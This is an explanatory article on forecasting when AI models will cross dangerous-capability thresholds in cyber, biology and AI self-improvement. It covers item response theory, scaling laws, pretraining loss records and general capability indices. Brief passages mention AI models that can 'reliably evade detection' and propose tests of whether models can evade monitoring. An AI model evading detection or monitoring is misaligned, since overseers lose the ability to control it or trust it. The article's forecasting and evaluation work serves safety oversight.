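# Forecasting when AI models will cross capability thresholds with psychometric and scaling models

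## What a capability threshold is and what it means to forecast one

Forecasting capability thresholds means estimating when AI models will first be able to do certain dangerous things, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems, helping an amateur make a biological weapon, or doing AI research at the level of an expert. AI developers and governments name these abilities in advance because models that have them need stronger safeguards. Developers then test each new model for them. Forecasters use statistical models to extrapolate from past test results, the computing power used in training, or the length of tasks that AI models can finish. Several of these statistical models come from psychometrics, the science of educational and psychological testing.

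### Thresholds and pass marks

A capability threshold is a level of ability, named in advance, at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. Developers set out their thresholds in documents usually called safety frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares the frameworks of twelve companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Amazon and NVIDIA.

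OpenAI has two. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and it has a High and a Critical threshold. In May 2026 the company added OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which restates much of this as numbered tiers for regulators. These are three of the thresholds in force in late 2026:

- In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from no more than a high-level goal.
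- In biology, a model is High if it gives meaningful help to novices, people with only basic technical training, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. The comparison is with the tools that were available in 2021.
- For AI research, the governance framework places self-improvement under "loss of control". A Tier 2 model has an impact "broadly equivalent to an expert human executing complex, sustained tasks", and it can also reliably evade detection. A Tier 3 model outdoes the best human experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods.

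OpenAI's models have already crossed some of these thresholds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, is Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology, and its first publicly released model to be High in AI self-improvement. For OpenAI, the thresholds left to forecast are therefore Critical in biology and Critical in AI self-improvement.

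Each of these thresholds is a claim about the world. Developers can't test the biology threshold directly, because that would mean giving a model to novices and seeing whether any of them made a pathogen. Instead, they run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test skills that could cause severe harm, using tasks that are safe to set and possible to score. A common one in cybersecurity is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string. The developer also chooses a pass mark in advance. Reaching it counts as a warning, which people take as evidence that the model has reached the threshold or that they can no longer rule it out.

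A model can reach the pass mark and still fall short of the threshold, because practice systems are simpler than real ones and rarely have anyone defending them. OpenAI acknowledges in its governance framework that passing some of its tests does not establish that a model has reached a threshold, though those tests can help rule it out. The company therefore also uses attacks by human experts, outside evaluations and what it calls a holistic judgment.

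The opposite error comes from weak elicitation. Elicitation is the prompts, tools, software and computing budget that testers use to get a model's best performance. A model that fails with poor tools may succeed with better ones six months later, with no change to the model. OpenAI therefore treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do, and it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not show that the model had not.

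The sentences that define thresholds are also vague. One critical post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, points out that the High threshold for biology could be about enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. A committee can still judge a finished model by weighing whatever evidence is available, but a forecaster needs a number to calculate with. So most forecasts of "when models will reach the threshold" actually predict the crossing date, the date on which a model first reaches the pass mark.

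Astra's history shows how far apart the two can be. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in the model, which was still unreleased. By September it had released the model as GPT-6 Astra and classed it as Critical. The most direct evidence came from expert-led testing rather than a score. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the model found unknown vulnerabilities in a browser and an operating-system kernel and built working exploits for them. The model's scores, meanwhile, showed saturation, the state in which models score so near the top of a test that it no longer separates them. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, and 98% on the hardest tier of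 the mathematics test FrontierMath.

### Why developers and regulators want a date

Safeguards take time to build, and a developer that relies on test results alone has no advance notice that it will need them. OpenAI reached its August conclusion about Astra from evaluations of "the past few days" and published it the next morning. It then had to tighten isolation, network access and weight protection for a model that already existed, and it paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements. OpenAI had more notice for the High threshold in biology, and it set out its preparations in June 2025 as its models approached that threshold.

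Some frameworks have attached consequences to reaching a threshold unprepared. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. (Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026.) Under such a rule, a company that neared a threshold a year earlier than forecast would have to pause if its safeguards weren't ready. Google DeepMind (2025) takes a less strict approach and applies safeguards before its models reach the critical levels, which still requires some idea of how near those levels are.

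Tests also happen at intervals, and late in the release process. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity group got access to the model on 26 October and issued a final report on 13 November, and the model was released to the public on 17 November. That left four days to act on the final report, although SecureBio had sent preliminary findings two weeks earlier and OpenAI had already fixed one fault SecureBio had reported.

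Test scores can rise sharply within a few months. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025 and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI responded by planning as though each new model could reach the High threshold. This is a reasonable alternative to forecasting, but it leads to more unnecessary preparation the further away the threshold is, and it doesn't help when a safeguard takes longer to build than the time between two models.

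The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a provider can show that it meets them by signing a voluntary code that calls for forecasts. Under Measure 1.1 of the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), each signatory's framework must contain "estimates of timelines when Signatories reasonably foresee that they will have a model" beyond the highest risk tier that any of the signatory's existing models has reached. The estimates may be "time ranges or probability distributions" and may draw on surveys, aggregate forecasts and work with other providers. The signatory must justify them and state its assumptions and uncertainties.

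Measure 4.1 in the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to define their tiers in terms of model capabilities, make them measurable, and always keep at least one tier that the model has not reached. Signatories therefore always have to estimate when a model will reach the next tier. They must also add a safety margin for such things as weak elicitation, and use their best efforts to collect information for the timeline estimates once a model is on the market.

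The Code doesn't prescribe a method for making the estimates or require anyone to compare them with events later. The public can't make that comparison either, at least for OpenAI, because the governance framework that serves as the company's public summary under the Code contains no dates. Signatories send the full, unredacted framework to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body, so any estimates would be in that version. The experts who chaired the drafting doubted that the Office had the staff to make much use of such material. In a statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute edition, they complained that nobody there had the job of scanning the frontier of AI development, and they recommended a foresight unit.

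### Ability, difficulty and slope

A percentage score belongs to one test. If a 2024 model scored 60% on an easy test and a 2026 model scores 40% on a hard one, the two numbers alone do not reveal how much models have improved. Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that deals with this by separating the test-taker from the test. An item is one question or task. Each AI model has an ability, written θ, which nobody observes directly, and each item has a difficulty, written b, on the same scale. The one-parameter model gives the chance of success as

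p = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns any value of θ − b into a probability of success. That probability is 50% when θ − b is zero, so a task's difficulty is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of succeeding.

Some items separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than others do. The two-parameter model adds a slope, a, also known as discrimination:

p = σ(a(θ − b)).

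Take a model with ability θ = 1 and three items of increasing difficulty.

| Item difficulty b | Chance of success, slope 1 | Chance of success, slope 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 88% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 27% | 12% |

The steeper slope makes the model more likely to solve the easy item and less likely to solve the hard one. If the slope were very steep, the model would solve almost every item whose difficulty is below its ability and almost none whose difficulty is above it.

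The analyst starts from a grid of right and wrong answers and looks for the values of θ, a and b that make those answers most probable. In the one-parameter model, the ability estimate is the value of θ at which the expected number of correct answers equals the actual number. Suppose a test has 100 items at each of the three difficulties in the table, all with slope 1. An AI model that solves 150 of the 300 items gets an estimate of θ = 1.

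A model that solves all 300 items gets no finite ability estimate, because every increase in θ makes a perfect score slightly more probable. A saturated benchmark has this problem, so a score of 100% on ExploitBench gives only a lower bound on Astra's skill at that kind of task. Scores just below 100% are nearly as uninformative. On a test whose items all have the same difficulty and a slope of 1, moving from 50% to 51% requires an increase of 0.04 units of ability, while moving from 98% to 99% requires 0.70. A couple of mislabelled answers near the top can therefore look like a large change in ability.

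The scale has no natural zero. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction, so only the differences between numbers are meaningful. To place models from different years on one scale, the analyst needs either items that both sets of models attempted or models that took both tests to link the tests. The research group Epoch AI builds its general score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, by linking many benchmarks in this way.

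### From a pass mark to a date

With those pieces a forecaster can calculate a crossing date. The first step is to estimate θ for models released at known times. The next is to fit a trend to the best models, in the simplest case a straight line that passes through ability θ0 at date t0 and rises by g units a year. The pass mark p* then has to become an ability. Setting p* = σ(a(θ* − b)) and solving for θ* gives

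θ* = b + ln(p*/(1 − p*))/a.

The logarithm is the log-odds of the pass mark: zero at 50%, positive above it, negative below. What remains is to find when the line reaches θ*:

t* = t0 + (θ* − θ0)/g.

Suppose a cyber test behaves like a single item with difficulty 3 and slope 1.5, that today's best model has ability 2, and that ability rises by 1.6 units a year. That model should score about 18%. The crossing date depends heavily on where the developer sets the pass mark.

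| Pass mark p* | Required ability θ* | Months from today |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.00 | 7.5 |
| 80% | 3.92 | 14.4 |
| 95% | 4.96 | 22.2 |

Every row makes the same assumptions about the models, so a forecaster who reports "about seven months" and one who reports "nearly two years" may agree on every fact about AI progress and disagree only about which score should count as crossing the threshold. Errors in the other inputs also change the dates. If the true difficulty is half a unit lower than assumed, every date in the table moves almost four months closer. If ability grows by 1.2 units a year instead of 1.6, the 80% crossing moves from 14 months away to 19.

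Real tests have many items, so a single b and a can't describe them. The required ability θ* is then the value of θ at which the average of all the item curves equals p*. There is no simple formula for it, but the average always rises with θ, so a computer can find θ* quickly. For the three items in the earlier table, with slope 1 and a pass mark of 80%, θ* is about 2.58. Treating the test as one item of average difficulty would give 2.39, which is too low because it ignores how much the hardest item lowers the average. A forecaster who ignored the spread in difficulty would therefore predict too early a date.

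A forecaster can do without most of this modelling when the scores come from the same exercise, because the unknowns b and a cancel. The capture-the-flag scores that Axios reported are an example. They rose from 27% to 76% in roughly three months, a gain of about 2.15 in log-odds. If that pace held, the score would pass 95% less than three months later. But this trend rests on only two points, the second model was one that OpenAI had specialised for coding, and the exercise was already close to saturation at the second point. IRT is useful because tests saturate this quickly, and it lets the forecaster carry a trend in ability from old tests to a new one that few models have taken.

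Asking experts for a date is the main alternative to this calculation, and the Code of Practice allows for it. The calculation has the advantage that its assumptions are in plain sight. There are four:

- The items stay as hard and as discriminating for future models as they were for past ones, with no difficulty drift, meaning no change in how hard an item is relative to the others.
- One ability, θ, governs success both on the tests that supply the trend and on the dangerous tasks.
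- Ability goes on rising by the same g each year until the crossing date.
- A model that scores p* on the test can do roughly what the threshold describes.

Test results can support or undermine the assumptions that the items are stable, that they measure a single ability, and that the trend is steady. Showing that the pass mark is meaningful takes evidence from outside the test, such as the evidence experts obtained when Astra broke a real browser.

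## Forecasting from training compute and loss

Forecasters can extrapolate test scores only after models have been tested, but they can start earlier by using what goes into a model. Developers build a large language model in two stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text and code. The second stage consists largely of reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens behaviour that scores well. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Loss measures how badly the pretrained model predicts text it has not seen.

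Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, a model assigns some probability to "chocolate". The cross-entropy loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to each token in a text. A lower loss is better. A loss of 0.99 means that the geometric mean of these probabilities is about 37%, and a loss of 0.69 means that it is about 50%.

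### The case for starting from the inputs

In many kinds of neural network, loss falls along an unusually smooth curve as compute grows. Developers trust the equations for these curves, known as scaling laws, enough to plan very expensive training runs from a series of cheap ones.

Also, a developer can measure loss as soon as pretraining ends, before RL begins and well before anyone runs a dangerous-capability evaluation. Planned compute is known even earlier, because it depends on chips and data centres that companies order long in advance. SecureBio's final report on GPT-6.2 Astra left only days to act, so even a few months of rough warning would be a large improvement.

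And loss keeps moving after tests stop. ExploitBench, which GPT-6 Astra saturated, can register nothing about later models, but their loss is still falling.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, makes the broadest version of this case in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argues that most of the techniques in modern AI only harness an intelligence that comes from the simpler process of training a model to predict, or equivalently compress, a very large body of data. If he is right, a single measure of how well a model predicts summarises the intelligence behind a wide range of abilities, including dangerous ones for which nobody has yet written a test.

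### From compute to loss to score

A safety framework sets its pass marks in test scores, so the forecaster still has to convert. The usual method has two steps, which Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, set out as a pair of equations:

L ≈ α·FLOP^(−β) + γ

score ≈ A·σ(B(L − l0)) + C

In the first equation, γ is the floor that loss approaches as compute increases, and α and β determine how far above the floor loss starts and how fast it falls. In the second, C is the score from guessing, A is the difference between C and the highest attainable score, and l0 is the loss at which a model scores halfway between the two. B sets the steepness of the curve and is negative because scores rise as loss falls. The capitals distinguish these constants from the slope a and difficulty b of a test item. L is often the loss on the test's own questions, which tracks the score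 more closely than loss on general text does.

In this example, the test has four options per question, so C is 0.25. The other parameters are α = 0.5, β = 0.15, γ = 0.5, B = −20 and l0 = 0.75. Compute is measured in multiples of a small pilot run, and today's best model is assumed to have used ten times the pilot's compute. The table also shows a rival curve for a forecaster who thinks faulty questions will keep every model from scoring above 75%.

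| Compute (pilot run = 1) | Loss | Score if the ceiling is 100% | Score if the ceiling is 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 26% | 26% |
| 10 (today) | 0.85 | 33% | 33% |
| 100 | 0.75 | 62% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 0.68 | 86% | 69% |

Both curves pass exactly through the two existing models. On one curve, a model reaches a pass mark of 80% with about 46 times today's compute, which is under three years away if the largest training run grows fourfold a year, while on the other no model ever reaches it. Even if the ceiling is known, the required compute doubles and the crossing comes six months later if l0 is 0.73 instead of 0.75.

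More small models would narrow this down, but only if some of them score well above chance, and on a hard test they don't. The second equation is much less reliable than the first. Truong and colleagues warn that it is sensitive to the settings and starting values of the fitting procedure, and that constants fitted to one family of models on one benchmark do not carry over to another. They also cite a 2025 paper by Lourie, Hu and Cho whose title states its conclusion, *Scaling laws are unreliable for downstream tasks*. Downstream tasks are tests of ability, as opposed to next-token prediction. Truong and colleagues agree that scores are harder to predict than loss, but they point to several studies in which the two-step method has worked.

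### The dispute over sudden abilities

Part of the mistrust goes back to 2022, when researchers described certain abilities as "emergent" because small models scored no better than chance and larger ones abruptly succeeded. If abilities really appear this way, a forecaster could study every model below the jump and find no sign that it was coming.

Some of these jumps come from how tasks are scored. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model gets credit only if every step is right. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes about 1% of its attempts. At 90% per step it completes 12%, at 95% it completes 36%, and at 99% it completes 82%. The score stays near zero and then rises sharply, even though accuracy on each step improves gradually.

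In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) report this doubt about discontinuous metrics, along with the objection that smaller models sometimes do well on tasks supposedly reserved for large ones. They proposed plotting performance against pretraining loss instead of model size or compute, and found that models with the same loss performed alike even when they differed in size and amount of training data. This is good evidence for using loss as the middle step, at least for models without much RL training.

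On multiple-choice tests, a model's accuracy can fluctuate even while the probability it gives the correct option rises steadily, because accuracy also depends on how it spreads the remaining probability. A model that gives the correct option a probability of 40% answers correctly if it spreads the other 60% evenly over three wrong options, but incorrectly if it puts 45% on one of them. Truong and colleagues therefore prefer to work with the probability of the correct option, which tends to improve more predictably than accuracy.

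The jumps still matter, because an attack on a computer system that requires 20 correct steps fails if the attacker gets only 19 right. Forecasters can extrapolate a smooth measure, the success rate per step, and then calculate when whole attempts will start to succeed. To do this, they need to know which steps a task consists of, which is feasible for a capture-the-flag exercise but much harder for making a pathogen.

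Another complaint is that smooth curves leave out what people most want to know. One commenter in the forum thread *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage* argues that the impact of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had nothing to do with its perplexity on a standard corpus. A forecaster could have predicted GPT-3's loss to two decimal places without knowing that it would be able to learn new tasks from a few examples.

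### Putting compute into item response theory

Truong and colleagues replace loss with ability. In their Item Response Scaling Laws, compute sets a model's ability, and ability together with the properties of each item sets the score:

θ ≈ m·log(FLOP) + k

score ≈ the average over all items of σ(a(θ − b))

Models in the same family share the constants m and k, while each item has its own slope a and difficulty b. Ability rises with the logarithm of compute, so each doubling of compute raises it by the same amount. If the compute used in the largest training run grows by a fixed factor each year, ability rises by a fixed amount each year, as the simplest crossing-date calculation assumes.

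This method requires much less estimation than the older one, which needs separate constants for every pairing of a model with a benchmark. Here the analyst estimates each item and each model only once, and a new model has to answer only enough items to estimate its θ. Truong and colleagues also fit the curves to the probability that a model answers correctly, whereas most item response work uses right-or-wrong answers. In their simulations of the one-parameter model, two test-takers were enough to recover the difficulties of 100 items from probabilities, compared with 64 or more from right-or-wrong answers.

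The main experiment used models with between 4 million and 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), pretrained on 25 different mixtures of data. Snapshots taken during training gave 6,612 checkpoints, each of which answered 37,682 questions from 10 multiple-choice benchmarks. Five of the data mixtures were used to calibrate the questions. For models trained on the other twenty, the method used only 50 questions per benchmark, choosing each one to be as informative as possible given the answers so far. It then predicted, from the smaller models, which mixtures would do best at 1 billion parameters.

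It matched the best conventional method on ARC Challenge, ARC Easy and MMLU, and beat it on four other benchmarks. On BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande it found no usable trend. Truong and colleagues attribute these failures to items that are too similar in difficulty. The standard deviation of item difficulty is 0.19 on BoolQ, against 0.55 on ARC Challenge. When all the questions are about equally hard, 50 of them give little information about a model's ability. The conventional methods did no better on the noisiest of these three benchmarks.

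The most relevant result for forecasting thresholds is that ability estimated on easy items can predict scores on hard ones, which is what a developer would like to do for a dangerous-capability evaluation that its current models fail. Truong and colleagues split each benchmark into an easy and a hard part, estimated ability from the easy part alone, and predicted how scores on the hard part would rise with compute. The predictions came close. Ability estimated on ARC Easy also predicted the curve for ARC Challenge, and in a smaller experiment on repeated attempts, ability estimated on one year's AIME mathematics competition carried over to the next year's.

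But the hard items in these experiments already had known difficulties, because other models had answered them. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs items calibrated in advance, and that difficulties measured under one test set-up may not hold under another. For a new test that no model can yet pass, right-or-wrong answers put no upper limit on how hard the items are, though partial-credit data might help. The experiment also tested only how well the method ranks data mixtures, not how well it predicts a date, and its largest models are tiny by 2026 standards.

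### The loss records of OpenAI and Anthropic

Until late 2026, outsiders had to test these ideas on small or openly available models, because the leading companies kept their losses secret. Then Pachocki's post of 22 November gave the losses of OpenAI's base models (models after pretraining and before RL) on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Private code makes a good test because a model cannot have memorised it. The notes titled *GPT 4.5* quote an earlier conversation in which OpenAI staff called the company's code their best held-out test and joked that a model is its loss on that code.

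*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70.

Two days later, three METR researchers analysed the record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). They fitted two straight lines to the released models, with a break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. OpenAI's newest internal model, which they left out of the fit, had a loss of 0.732 in November. At the recent rate, OpenAI would enter Pachocki's window within three months of that model and pass through it in four. At the older rate, OpenAI would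 take about a year and a half to enter it.

Scaling laws did not predict the break. In the first equation, each tenfold increase in compute reduces loss by less than the one before, so the curve should flatten if compute grows steadily. A sudden steepening implies that better algorithms or data changed the constants, or that compute jumped. Extrapolating the losses of OpenAI's models at the end of 2025 would have predicted very little progress in 2026.

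Some of the bend may come from the measurement. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the bend is an artefact, and points out that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which would disturb any comparison per token. Mowshowitz still thinks the acceleration is probably real. Ord has also objected that newer models train on more code, which gives them an advantage on a test made of code. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov found that, for models with downloadable weights, loss related to ability in much the same way whether it was measured on web text, code or a miscellaneous mixture.

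General ability did not speed up to match, which is harder to explain. METR estimated the acceleration in loss at 4 to 10 times but found no comparable change in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's hypothesis, offered on 5 December, that models differ in how well they use many output tokens. Loss depends on predicting one token at a time, but a model under test may write thousands before it answers, so better prediction need not bring an equal improvement in its answers.

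### Where loss and ability part

Pachocki proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on loss, and stop at each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Anthropic responded with its own loss record and a list of objections. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he thinks it is a poor basis for such limits, mainly because it leaves out RL.

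The two companies' records contain clear examples. The index in the table is Anthropic's in-house version of the ECI. Each company measures loss on its own code, so only losses from the same company are comparable.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
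| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The three Sonnet models have the same loss, but their scores differ by ten points. GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss, but their scores are 22 points apart. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes that gap largely to RL. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points below it. A limit set between their two losses would have blocked GPT-4.5, the weaker model, and allowed o3. A forecast based on loss would also have put their crossing dates in the wrong order.

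Kaplan also worries that once a model's loss has consequences for its developer, the developer could make it look worse by winding down the learning rate differently at the end of pretraining, adding a second training objective, or leaving the evaluation text in a format the model is not used to. These changes need not weaken the finished product, and customers don't pay for low loss. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but can be arbitrarily capable. Companies would also move effort into RL if pretraining were limited. Either response would break the historical relation between loss and ability that the forecast depends on.

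Defenders of loss as a predictor can reasonably reply that RL adds to what pretraining supplies and that the addition can be estimated. Ivanov's study is the best evidence for this. Ivanov predicted the ECI of 19 open-weight reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem in writing before answering), released between January 2025 and July 2026, from each one's base model loss and release date. Together, the two account for 90% of the variation in ECI (R² = 0.90). At a fixed loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year by which the best open-weight models improved overall. A forecaster can therefore keep loss in the forecasting model and add a yearly allowance for everything else.

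In Anthropic's recent figures, lower loss also goes with higher index scores. 机器之心 lists both for seven of its models from 2026, from Fable 5 (loss 0.250, score 169.9) to an unreleased November model (loss 0.225, score 186.3). In 20 of the 21 possible pairs, the model with the lower loss has the higher score. The exception is the pair of Opus 5.5 and an internal model from August, which had a lower loss but a slightly lower score.

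The cases in the table where loss predicts poorly mostly date from 2024 and early 2025, when developers were first applying RL on a large scale. Ivanov's models all come from after that change. Loss therefore seems to work well as long as developers keep training in roughly the same way, but badly when they adopt a new method. The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 would have far exceeded an allowance of seven points a year, and nobody fitting curves to earlier models had grounds for a larger allowance. Pachocki's proposal allows for this problem, since it would base limits on loss "and other measurements".

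Even a perfect forecast of loss wouldn't be enough to predict which capabilities a model will have. Mowshowitz reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI developers, observed of OpenAI's chart that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki's window gives a range of losses for "transformative" capabilities but doesn't name them, so a developer can't tell from it whether to prepare for the biology threshold or the one for AI self-improvement.

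### Compute as a trigger for testing

Safety policies once used these ideas to decide when to test. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, called for new evaluations after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", and the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from the same year, after every twofold increase. Effective compute corrects raw compute for better methods. In its loss-based version, it is the amount of compute that an older training recipe would have needed to reach the same loss:

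effective FLOP = (α/(L − γ))^(1/β)

With the constants from the earlier example, a model that used 10 units of compute but reached a loss of 0.75 has an effective compute of about 100, because the old recipe would have needed about 100 units to reach that loss. The trigger is attractive for a safety policy because it works as a crude forecast. If ability rises smoothly with effective compute, a developer that tests at every fourfold increase should never find that its model is already far past a threshold.

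However, effective compute calculated from pretraining loss misses the same gains that loss does, such as those from RL and better tools. The three Sonnets would have had identical effective compute, so the ten-point difference between them would not have triggered a test. Anthropic's 2023 policy addressed this risk by also requiring evaluations every three months, which would catch these gains as long as they accumulated slowly.

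Raw compute has held up less well as a predictor of capability. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10^26 FLOP to decide which models count as frontier models. Anthropic disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than that. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*, which discusses what this means for treaties that rely on monitoring compute, that the figure includes post-training. A commenter there replied that the strongest models could still have used more, since Anthropic said only "most". Still, Kaplan expects that a developer may be able to stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26 FLOP, since algorithmic progress now accounts for most of the growth in capability. Anthropic has asked since June for a lower legal threshold of 10^25 FLOP. That would cover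 more models for a while, but any fixed threshold will miss more capable models as algorithms improve.

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned in January 2025 that laws on frontier AI assumed that larger pretraining runs were the path to more capable models, just as companies were turning to "reasoning" at the time of use. That shift did happen, but Caputo also saw growing evidence that pretraining might be reaching its limits, which model losses in 2026 rule out.

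A fixed limit on loss would also give less warning over time, though the decline would be slower. Ivanov estimates that models at the same loss score 6.9 index points higher each year, so a limit that gives a year's notice in 2026 would give less in 2027. A developer would have to keep tightening the limit, and would need to test finished models regularly to know by how much. Forecasters can also predict scores directly from compute or release date, without using loss. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares several inputs, including these two.

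Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with measurements taken after RL: a general index such as the ECI, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research. This is a sensible approach to dating a threshold. A developer who sees a low loss can start preparing safeguards before the model is finished, but has to use scores from finished models to estimate the date.

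## Forecasting from a general capability score

There are plenty of scores for finished models, but they are spread across dozens of tests, and most tests separate the leading models for only a year or two before those models score near the maximum. A forecaster can get a longer record to extrapolate by treating every test as a rough measurement of the same underlying ability.

### The case for a single ability

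AI models' scores on different tests tend to rise and fall together. A model that beats another at competition mathematics usually beats it at programming and science questions too, although different people wrote the tests for different purposes. As long as that holds, a model's scores on ten tests are a good guide to its score on an eleventh, and an estimate of its general capability based on all ten is steadier than any one score.

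Overlapping tests also let researchers compare models that were never evaluated on the same test. The scores below, from Epoch AI, cover GSM8K (school word problems), OTIS Mock AIME (competition problems) and the first three tiers of FrontierMath.

| Model | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B (February 2023) | 11% | – | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (May 2024) | 82% | 4% | – |
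| o4-mini (April 2025) | – | 82% | 17% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | – | 91% | 27% |

LLaMA-7B and GPT-5 have no test in common here, but Gemini 1.5 Flash took the first and second tests and o4-mini took the second and third, which links all three. If the first two tests both have a slope of 1, Gemini's scores imply that the competition problems are 4.7 units harder than the school problems. This estimate is weak because it relies on one model. If Gemini had scored 2% on the competition problems instead of 4%, the gap would be 5.4 units. Several other models also took the first two tests, and a statistical fit can use all of their scores.

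The method needs no compute figures, which developers of leading models often keep secret. It also reflects the effects of RL and better tools, which loss does not. It is cheap because other people have already run the tests.

### Observational scaling laws and Sloth

Fitting an ordinary scaling law requires training a series of models of different sizes. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) instead used about 100 existing public models. It applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of test scores that accounts for the most variation between models. This combination explained about 80% of the variance. If there had been ten unrelated tests with equal variance, it would have explained only about 10%.

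Model families differed in how efficiently they turned compute into ability, but the same relation between ability and test scores held for all of them. Using this relation, Ruan and colleagues showed that several supposedly emergent abilities follow smooth S-curves that can be predicted from small models alone. They also used simpler tests that don't involve acting as an agent to predict how well GPT-4 would use tools over many steps. This is close to the prediction a developer wants for a dangerous-capability evaluation. Pimpale and colleagues later forecast agent benchmarks by first predicting a general capability score and then predicting benchmark performance from that score.

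Sloth, a method Polo and colleagues published in December 2024, replaced the single ability with a few skills, such as reasoning and instruction following. Each skill depends on a model's size and the amount of its training data, and each model family has its own efficiency in turning these into skill. Because the families share the rest of the equation, the method can predict a large model's scores without data from a whole series of smaller models in the same family.

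Both methods still tie ability to training inputs, so they are hard to apply to commercial models whose developers don't disclose those inputs.

### The Rosetta Stone model

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, left the training inputs out. They modelled each score as

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the AI model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. This is the two-parameter curve from item response theory, with a whole benchmark in place of a single item. The slope therefore also reflects how varied the benchmark's questions are. If they range from very easy to very hard, models gain points gradually and the slope is shallow.

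The data consisted of 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairings. Some scores came from Epoch AI's own tests, which it runs consistently, and the rest came from outside sources whose prompts and tools varied. Ho and colleagues left out any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because such a model does little to link the benchmarks. The main analysis covers 2023 onwards.

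A computer starts with every ability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them to minimize the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores. A mild penalty on large values discourages extreme estimates. The fit takes a few seconds.

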